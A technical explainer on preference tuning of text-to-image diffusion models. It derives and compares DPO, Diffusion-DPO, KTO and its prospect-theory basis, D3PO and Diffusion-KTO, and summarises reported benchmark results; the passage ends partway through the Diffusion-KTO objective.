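# Training Diffusion Models on Liked and Disliked Images: KTO-Style and Other Single-Label Losses

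## Diffusion models, preference data and the need for pairs

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. After this, its pictures often still have badly drawn hands or lack things mentioned in the prompt, so developers may train it further on people's opinions of generated images, which is called preference tuning. Usually a person gives an opinion by comparing two images made from the same prompt and picking the better one. Single-label methods need only a "like" or "dislike" on one image. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of these methods, Diffusion-KTO, which is based on a method for language models called KTO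 (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization).

The standard theory of preference tuning contains a normalizing constant that nobody can compute in practice. Comparing two images for the same prompt has a mathematical advantage because the constant cancels, whereas it remains when an image is judged on its own.

### Training by removing noise

The usual training recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

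$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_t$ runs from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number, and in a text-to-image model also the prompt $c$. Its output is an estimate of the noise. The loss, the number that training drives down, is the average denoising error:

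$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise at step $T$ and works backwards to $x_0$. At each step it removes a scaled portion of the noise it predicts and adds a little fresh noise.

A strict derivation gives each step $t$ its own weight in the loss. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights and got much better images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

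Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in most of the research below, runs the same procedure on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design to save computing power. An autoencoder shrinks the picture, the diffusion model works in the smaller space, and the text enters through cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes images of 512 by 512 pixels. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, its developers trained an earlier version for another 595,000 steps on images that had passed an aesthetic filter. Its successors SD3 and Flux use a transformer instead of a U-Net network, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025). Researchers still tune the older version 1.5 because they can compare their results with earlier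 ones.

### The probability of a finished image

Methods for tuning language models need to know how probable the model makes a given output. For text this is easy, since the model assigns a probability to each word fragment in turn and one multiplies them. A diffusion model reaches its picture through a thousand noisy intermediate images, and a vast number of different routes could end at the same picture. Its probability is the sum over all of them, and each route's probability is that of its starting noise $x_T$ multiplied by those of its steps:

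$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int\!\cdots\!\int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\Big]\, p(x_T)\; dx_T \cdots dx_1$$

Every intermediate image has as many dimensions as the final picture, and each step uses a neural network, so the integral cannot be solved in practice. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason that reinforcement-learning methods for language models cannot be applied directly to diffusion models.

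The probability of a single step is much easier to compute, because the move from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ follows a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the predicted noise. Ho and colleagues also trained on an upper bound on the negative log-probability of an image. This bound is a sum of terms, one per step, and nearly all of them are weighted denoising errors. A model that denoises an image well therefore, roughly speaking, gives it a high probability. Preference methods for diffusion models rely heavily on substituting denoising error for the negative log-probability.

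### Reward and the reference model

Suppose a number $r(c, x)$, the reward, measures how much people like image $x$ for prompt $c$. Raising the reward without limit tends to ruin a model, which drifts into a narrow set of outputs. The usual aim therefore has two parts, with a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, as an anchor:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(c,x)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

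The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model $p^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\; e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

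Here $Z(c)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every image the reference model could produce for that prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The term with the ratio is the implicit reward. It is positive for an image that tuning should make more probable and negative for one it should make less probable. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, point out that $\beta \log Z(c)$ is therefore a baseline. The ideal model raises the probability of an image exactly when its reward exceeds the baseline for its prompt. The baseline varies by prompt and is high where the reference model already makes pictures people like.

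### How a pair removes the unknown term

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round $Z(c)$ for language models. They began with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers $x^w$ (the winner) to $x^l$ (the loser) depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

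Putting the rearranged reward into that gap gives

$$\Big[\beta \log \tfrac{p^*(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)\Big] - \Big[\beta \log \tfrac{p^*(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)\Big]$$

and the two copies of $\beta \log Z(c)$ cancel, because both images answer the same prompt. What remains is a difference of implicit rewards. For the trained model $p_\theta$, the implicit reward is $\hat r_\theta(c,x) = \beta\,[\log p_\theta(x\mid c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)]$. Fitting this model to people's recorded choices then gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

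$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c,x^w) - \hat r_\theta(c,x^l)\big)$$

Suppose the baseline for a prompt is 4 and two images have rewards 5 and 3. Their ideal implicit rewards are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. If the reference model were much better at this prompt and the baseline were 10, the implicit rewards would be −5 and −7, but the gap, which is all DPO needs, would still be 2. With only the image with reward 5, we would need to know the baseline, because the image's probability should rise if the baseline is 4 and fall if it is 10. Two images from different prompts would not solve this problem, because their baselines differ and the difference stays in the formula.

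Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount changes neither the choices the Bradley-Terry model predicts nor the best model. Pairs therefore cannot reveal the level of the reward, and DPO does not need it, but a like or dislike is a judgement of that level. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that with single examples the prompt-dependent term does not cancel and must be learned explicitly. KTO and related methods substitute another quantity for it.

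### DPO for diffusion models

The DPO loss still contains the probability of a finished output, which is intractable to compute for a diffusion model. Wallace, Dang and colleagues removed it in stages in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. They attached the reward to the whole route from noise to image and penalized drift along that route, which is an upper bound on the drift in the final images. Jensen's inequality then let them replace the sum over all steps with one step drawn at random. Sampling the model's own routes to a given image is also intractable, so they approximated them with the ordinary noising process, which adds noise to the image.

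The resulting loss, Diffusion-DPO, uses nothing but denoising errors. Write $d$ for the trained model's error on a noisy image minus the reference model's error on the same one:

$$d(x_t) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T \omega_t\,\big[\,d(x_t^w) - d(x_t^l)\,\big]\Big)$$

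The weight $\omega_t$ is constant in practice. A negative $d$ means that the trained model denoises that image better than the reference model does, so $-d$, suitably scaled, is used in place of the implicit reward. The loss falls when the model improves on the preferred image and when it gets worse on the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two images' $d$ values, it can also fall when the model gets worse on both, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected image.

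Wallace and colleagues included $T$ in $\beta$ and found that $\beta$ values between 2,000 and 5,000 worked well. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL. On one benchmark of 1,632 prompts, human raters preferred the tuned XL model's images to the base model's 70% of the time.

### What comparisons and single labels record

A comparison records which of two images someone preferred, but not how good either one is. Picking the less mangled of two faces leaves the same record as picking the finer of two excellent portraits. Ties are also a problem. Wallace and colleagues discarded about 12% of their pairs because neither image had won. With single labels, each of those pairs could have become two likes or two dislikes.

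Comparisons also take more work to collect, since someone has to generate at least two images per prompt and show them together. Xu and colleagues' trained annotators took two months to annotate 8,878 prompts. The resulting labels were still noisy, as annotators agreed with one another on about 65% of pairs. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that agreement varied with how different the images were. It was 93% when images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 were compared with those from the much weaker GLIDE, but 65% when they were compared with those from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

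The main argument for single labels is that they are easier to get. Li and colleagues argue that the web already holds many likes and dislikes, and that people can judge an image without comparing it to another. That is plausible, though they made their own training labels by splitting up an existing set of pairs. Single labels also don't show which of two liked images is better, and each label depends on the rater's own standard and on how hard the prompt was.

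An early experiment with such labels shows how much they depend on the prompt. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from simple prompts such as "two green dogs on the table", and had people mark each as good or bad according to whether it matched the text. The share marked good was 70% for prompts about colour but only 34% for prompts about the number of objects. A "bad" label is therefore expected for a counting prompt but not for a colour prompt, and the baseline $\beta\log Z(c)$ would absorb this difference.

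Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict these labels, then fine-tuned the image generator on its own images, weighting each by its predicted reward. Because the labels were 1 for good and 0 for bad, a bad image had little effect on training and did not push the generator away from similar images. In half of the test cases, at least seven of nine raters judged the tuned model's images a better match to the prompt. Realism suffered, however, with FID rising from 14.0 to 16.8, and to 26.6 when the researchers trained on the human-labelled images alone. They thought good-or-bad labels suited their prompts because the criterion was clear, but expected rankings to be more informative for artistic or open-ended prompts, which are closer to questions of taste in pictures.

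Star ratings fall in between. Comparing scores turns them into pairs, but Bai and colleagues object that this discards the absolute scale and can amplify noise when the scores are close.

### Pick-a-Pic and the automatic scorers

Most of the experiments use one dataset, *Pick-a-Pic*. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected it through a web application they built, in which people typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, so a favourite could win several rounds in a row. Their experiments used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. With ties excluded, the later version 2 gave Wallace and colleagues 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts. A strength of the data is that the choices come from people who wanted the pictures, but the prompts are unevenly represented. Wu and colleagues calculated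 that 35% of the examples have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. The data also include anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used to assemble individual histories for 631 people.

Human judging is slow, so researchers mostly measure progress with automatic scorers, models that assign a number to an image. Five recur:

- CLIP is a general model that places images and texts in a shared space. The CLIP score is the similarity between picture and prompt, and so measures fit to the text more than beauty.
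- The LAION aesthetics predictor ignores the prompt and estimates visual appeal. It learned from absolute ratings of single images.
- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain's team trained further on Pick-a-Pic.
- HPS v2 is also a retrained CLIP. Wu and colleagues used 798,090 choices among 433,760 images, and took care to include several kinds of generator. A successor, *HPSv3* (2025), now exists.
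- ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model, which Xu and colleagues trained on 136,892 comparisons by paid annotators.

None of these scorers predicts taste especially well. On held-out Pick-a-Pic choices, with half credit for some ties, Kirstain and colleagues measured 70.5% accuracy for PickScore, 60.8% for CLIP and 56.8% for the aesthetics predictor, which is no better than random guessing. Human judges who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%. PickScore was also trained on data from the same source as most of the tuned models, so its scores tend to favor them. The scorers can also disagree. When Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs ranked by the aesthetics predictor, its aesthetics scores went up but its CLIP scores went down.

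## How KTO turns prospect theory into a training loss

A training loss that learns from a single "like" needs a level that separates good outputs from bad ones. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea for this level from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value uncertain gains and losses of money. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues developed KTO for language models, so the outputs in this section are written answers rather than images.

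### Prospect theory

Older economic theory held that people value a gamble by adding up the usefulness of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Experiments kept contradicting this, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 as a better description. KTO builds on the later version by Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Its value function gives the value $v$ that a person places on an outcome $z$. If $x = z - z_0$ is the distance of the outcome from some level $z_0$, then

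$$v = x^{\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain } (x \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|x|^{\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss } (x < 0)$$

People judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below the reference point $z_0$, not by the total wealth it leaves them with. An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 gives diminishing sensitivity, meaning each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. A $\lambda$ above 1 gives loss aversion, meaning a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

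Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed a gamble next to a series of guaranteed amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

Suppose someone offers you a coin toss in which you win \$150 or lose \$100. Your average gain would be \$25, but with the median numbers, the win has a value of $150^{0.88} \approx 82$ and the loss has a value of $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88} \approx -129$. These average about −24, so you would decline. By this formula, you would accept only if the prize were at least about \$251. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students directly how large the prize would have to be, the median answer was \$202. The curve therefore overstates their caution somewhat, but both figures are at least twice the loss.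 Diminishing sensitivity has a much weaker effect than loss aversion at these parameter values. The first \$100 of a gain is worth about 58 units and the second \$100 about 48.

The calculation above gave both sides of the coin equal weight. In the full theory, a weighting function also distorts probabilities, so people give too much weight to rare outcomes. For example, the students valued a 1% chance of \$200 at \$10, though it pays only \$2 on average.

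### From money to model outputs

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced dollars with the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer, which is the implicit reward without its factor $\beta$. An answer counts as a gain when this log-ratio is above the reference point and as a loss when it is below.

KTO replaces prospect theory's power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, the S-shaped curve also used in DPO, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic curve also bends downwards for gains and upwards for losses, so it preserves diminishing sensitivity. The effect is much stronger, though, because the logistic curve levels off at 1, whereas the power function with $\alpha = 0.88$ is nearly straight and has no upper limit. The parameter $\beta$ controls how soon the logistic curve levels off, and the KTO paper describes it as the degree of risk aversion.

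KTO represents loss aversion with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable (liked) answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable (disliked) ones. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ applies to any outcome below the reference point, but in KTO the weight depends on the label, so a liked answer to which the model currently assigns too little probability still gets $\lambda_D$ even though it lies on the loss side of the curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the two meanings of $\lambda$ to coincide by the end of training, if by then all liked answers lie above the reference point and all disliked ones below it.

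In practice, the weights mostly correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation, the weighting is asymmetric "to reflect human loss aversion", but the software sets both weights to 1 by default, so the default loss includes no loss aversion.

The KTO paper leaves out prospect theory's weighting function on the grounds that people do not see the full range of answers a language model might give, so they have no probabilities to distort.

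### The KTO loss

Write $c$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\hat r_\theta(c,y)$ for the implicit reward, now with its factor $\beta$. The reference point is

$$z_0(c) = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the distance from the reference point in the direction the label asks for:

$$m = \begin{cases} \hat r_\theta(c,y) - z_0(c) & \text{if } y \text{ is liked} \\ z_0(c) - \hat r_\theta(c,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is disliked} \end{cases}$$

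and the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y\,(1 - \sigma(m))\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. Training lowers the loss by raising the margin, so it makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. No term needs a second answer to the same prompt.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence in $z_0$ is the average log-ratio over the answers that the trained model would itself write for the prompt. The reference point is therefore the implicit reward of a typical answer, and a liked answer has to beat it. This also deals, in principle, with the unknown baseline $\beta \log Z(c)$ that makes single labels hard to use. For the ideal model $p^*$, the implicit reward of an answer is $r(c,y) - \beta\log Z(c)$. The average over the model's own answers contains the same constant, so subtraction removes it:

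$$\hat r(c,y) - z_0(c) = r(c,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p^*}\,[r(c,y')]$$

The remaining quantity measures how much better the answer is than the ideal model's usual answers to that prompt. Sampling those answers during training would be slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate shared across a whole batch, which makes the cancellation inexact.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio for an answer is 15 and the divergence is 5. The implicit reward is then 1.5, the reference point 0.5 and the margin 1. With a weight of 1, a liked answer contributes $1 - \sigma(1) \approx 0.27$ to the loss. If the same answer were disliked, the margin would be −1 and the contribution about 0.73.

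How strongly an example changes the model depends on the slope of the curve at its margin. The gradient of the loss for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid c)$$

with a minus sign for liked answers and a plus sign for disliked ones. The factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.2 at 1 or −1, and only 0.002 at 6 or −6. Examples the model already handles well therefore have little further effect, and neither do examples it gets badly wrong.

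Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a liked answer with a very low margin may be mislabeled. They also point out a drawback, which is that the answer may be correctly labeled but hard to learn, in which case the model never learns it.

Training treats the reference point $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so $z_0$ does not directly pull the model back towards the reference model. However, $z_0$ still determines where each example lies on the curve. If the model raises the probability of a liked answer through a crude change that also moves it far from the reference model, the divergence rises too and the margin hardly improves.

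### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argued that earlier methods already had some of the features of prospect theory. They defined a family of "human-aware losses", which are losses that can be written in the form

$$f = \mathbb{E}\Big[a_{c,y}\; v_{c,y}\big(r_\theta(c,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}\,[r_\theta(c,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a scaling factor, $v$ is a function that never decreases, $a$ is a nonzero coefficient and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data. $Q$ is the distribution of answers that sets the reference point. It may depend on the model being trained, but the other terms may not. KTO fits this form if $Q$ is the model being trained.

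DPO fits it too. Its loss for a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(c,y^w) - \hat r_\theta(c,y^l)\big)$$

DPO fits the definition with the prompt and the rejected answer together as the input and the preferred answer as the output. If $Q$ always returns $y^l$, the reference point is the implicit reward of the rejected answer. Setting $v = \log\sigma$, $a = -1$ and $C = 0$ then gives exactly the DPO loss. DPO therefore compares a good answer with one particular bad answer, rather than with the average of what the model would write, as KTO does.

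If the trained model and the reference model are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss must equal the same constant whatever the model is. Conditional supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to write good or bad answers on command, does not use a human-aware loss, because its loss in this case still depends on how probable the model makes the training text.

The definition is very broad, however. The curve $v$ does not have to show loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, and even a straight line would qualify. PPO-Clip, a standard reinforcement-learning loss, also qualifies. The authors say they chose "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" and did not mean that a simple formula fully describes human behaviour.

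They compared two members of the family with two losses outside it, on seven language models. The members did as well or better at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One member, a simplified form of PPO whose only rewards were +1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, matched DPO on every model except the largest. This suggested that binary labels might be enough.

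### The 2024 results against DPO

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in existing preference datasets into one liked and one disliked answer. They trained four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers were better than the good answers in the dataset, many of them written by people.

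KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size when both followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. KTO may have done better partly because DPO without SFT produced much longer answers, which tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation.

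The biggest difference between KTO and DPO was in mathematics. After tuning on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic feedback, a model called Zephyr solved 53.5% of the school-level problems in GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO.

These experiments left open whether KTO benefited from labels that came from pairs. To test this, the authors randomly discarded up to 90% of the liked answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and gave the remaining liked answers more weight. Most disliked answers then had no liked counterpart, yet KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete pairs. This is good evidence that KTO works with unpaired and unbalanced data, though the labels still came from comparisons.

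In another test, they used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, but kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals were ±3.6 or ±3.7 points, so the safest reading is that KTO did about as well as DPO with far less data.

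Workers at an annotation company also compared answers from the full KTO and DPO models with the OpenAssistant answers. Excluding questions that needed specialist knowledge left 214 comparisons for each method. The KTO model won 72.9% of its comparisons and the DPO model 62.1%, a difference significant at the 5% level. With GPT-4 as the judge, the difference on this dataset had not been significant. The human comparison is the most direct evidence that people preferred KTO's answers, but it covers one model and one dataset.

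One explanation in the KTO paper is that KTO handles contradictory feedback better. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$. If the reference model made B 100 times as probable as A, the tuned model would still write B more often. A KTO step with equal weights always raises the probability of A relative to B. This is correct, but it compares where DPO ends up with the direction of a KTO step. DPO also moves towards A when it starts from the reference model, and then stops sooner. According to the paper, DPO should work better when preference data contain little noise and few contradictions.

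### Later comparisons

Later work does not support a general advantage for KTO. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom also worked on the original KTO paper, compared KTO with DPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They again split DPO's pairs to make data for KTO, and they matched the number of training steps. They also tried both losses on fresh answers that the model wrote during training and a reward model then scored. They made "humanline" versions of each loss, which are meant to restore the probability weighting that KTO had left out. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

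| Training setup | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 17.40 | 18.07 |
| Fixed dataset, humanline version | 22.19 | 24.82 |
| Fresh answers | 22.45 | 24.96 |
| Fresh answers, humanline version | 22.79 | 26.84 |

DPO is ahead in every row. Liu and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.35 points for similar DPO runs, so the gap in the first row is well within the benchmark's error. The type of data mattered much more than the choice between the two losses.

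Tuning may explain some of the earlier disagreement. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of a range of losses. After this tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. They did not test KTO, but they did test APO-Zero, which is KTO with equal weights and a reference point fixed at zero. Results depended most on whether a loss compared two answers or scored each one separately. They trace this to biases specific to each prompt, which cancel when a loss compares two answers to the same prompt. However, they used only paired data, where a single-label loss has the least to offer. The tuning in the 2024 comparison did not favour KTO, since Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly used DPO's usual learning rate and later found that KTO works best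 at a rate 2 to 10 times higher.

Results from 2026 vary with the task. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares KTO and DPO on the same passing and failing programs, and the two came within 0.012 of each other on all seven reported scores. In *Bathys* (2026), a report on AI agents that search for information, KTO produced a stronger and more stable model than DPO from the same pool of data. The developers note, however, that the two losses used the data in different forms, so they were comparing whole training recipes.

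Large gaps on a single benchmark, like the 13.5 points on GSM8K, are also reason for some caution. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods including KTO and DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K problems. Scores on GSM8K differed by up to 19.3 points, but scores on general reasoning tests differed by only 0.47 points, and no method meaningfully changed the model's original performance on those tests. The ranking of methods also changed with model size.

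### Whether the loss models human judgement

Ethayarajh and colleagues did not fit any part of the Kahneman-Tversky Optimization loss to people's judgements of answers, although the name suggests that the method works because it reflects how people judge things. They write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they leave finding the right one to future work.

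KTO also changes what the curve measures. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, $z$ was an amount of money that the student could see and care about, whereas in KTO it is a ratio of probabilities from two models. Someone who reads a helpful answer gains nothing from one model being more likely than another to write it, and usually can't know this. The ratio makes sense as an estimate of reward under the theory behind DPO, but that theory does not depend on prospect theory.

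The strongest evidence for the psychological reading is that changing the curve generally made the tuned models worse, and that KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. The first result shows that the curve's shape matters for training, but this could be because of how the curve handles noisy or difficult examples. To explain the second, the KTO paper suggests that fitting people's choices does not necessarily maximize their utility. It proves that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves the choices unchanged but alters the utilities. But the proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards shift. If the reference point is an average of those rewards, it shifts with them and the utilities stay the same.

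Liu and colleagues provide a further test by restoring a part of prospect theory that KTO left out. On a fixed dataset, this raised KTO's score from 17.40 to 22.19. Their method, humanline, regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and limits how far the probability ratio of any word fragment can go. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which may help for reasons unrelated to human perception. A humanline loss also worked well for mathematical reasoning, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how people feel about it. Liu and colleagues assumed that people distort the probabilities of model outputs in the same way as those of monetary gambles, and they acknowledge that this may not be true.

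## Applying the loss to single denoising steps

KTO needs the log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a finished output. This is intractable for a diffusion model because each probability is a sum over every route from noise to the picture. One sampled route would give an estimate, but training on it requires storing the network's intermediate results for every step. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) put the memory use at about 6 GB per intermediate image and more than 100 GB for a whole route, even with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Their method, D3PO, instead trains on one denoising step at a time. Li and colleagues built Diffusion-KTO on the same idea.

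### Denoising as a series of decisions

D3PO describes image generation as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action. The state is the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the model's probability for that step, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.

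People can judge the finished picture but not a half-denoised one. The theory therefore needs an action value $Q^*(x_t,x_{t-1})$, which is the reward one can expect for the finished picture if the model takes this step and then continues in the best possible way. D3PO maximizes this value at each step while penalizing drift from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[Q^*(x_t,x_{t-1})] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)$$

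Yang and colleagues give the solution as $p^* = p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$, which rearranges to

$$Q^*(x_t,x_{t-1}) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

This looks like the implicit reward in DPO, but the right-hand side is missing the term $\beta\log Z(x_t,c)$. The exact solution divides by the normalizing constant $Z(x_t,c)$. The proof in the D3PO paper leaves it out, treating the product as if it were already a probability distribution.

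The missing term measures how promising the noisy image $x_t$ already is. D3PO compares two images that start from the same noise, so the term cancels at the first step, but not at later steps, where the two noisy images differ. With a single image, it never cancels. Subtracting a reference point, as KTO does for text, could remove the term, but only if the reference point were computed separately for each $x_t$, whereas Diffusion-KTO uses one estimate for a whole batch.

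D3PO also has to turn a judgement of a finished image into a judgement of each step. Yang and colleagues borrowed a convention from game-playing programs, which count every move in a won game as good. They assume that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the rejected one. With 20 denoising steps, one comparison gives 20 training examples. The assumption is crude, because rejecting an image for a mangled hand also penalizes the early steps that set its composition.

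Some of D3PO's training data came from labels on single images. In one experiment, people tagged the deformed images among 1,000 generated pictures of a hand in each of five rounds. In a similar experiment with anime characters, the researchers counted every untagged image as better than every deformed one, without ranking the images within either group. Deformities became less common in both experiments. To improve how well images fit the prompt, the researchers collected comparisons between images instead. Raters then chose among images from four models for each of 300 prompts, and picked D3PO's 55.7% of the time. They picked the reward-weighted method of Lee and colleagues 18.7% of the time, the original model 14.7%, and the model fine-tuned on the preferred images 11%.

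### The Diffusion-KTO objective

Li and colleagues kept the action value but passed it through a utility function $U$, for which their main version uses KTO's S-shaped logistic curve. With $z_0$ for the reference point, they begin with

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\,x_{t-1})\sim p_\theta}\big[U\big(Q(x_t,x_{t-1}) - z_0\big)\big]$$

Here the average runs over steps that the trained model itself takes, and $Q$ measures how good those steps are. The next formula changes both of these:

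$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim \mathcal{D},\;t}\left[U\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)} - z_0\right)\right]$$

The first change is to replace $Q$ with a log-ratio. D3PO's relation holds for the optimal model $p^*$, but the formula uses the current model $p_\theta$. Until training has finished, the log-ratio measures only how much more or less probable training has made a step, not how good the step is. DPO makes the same substitution but then fits the log-ratios to people's choices. Maximizing the formula above would make every image in the dataset more probable, including the disliked ones.

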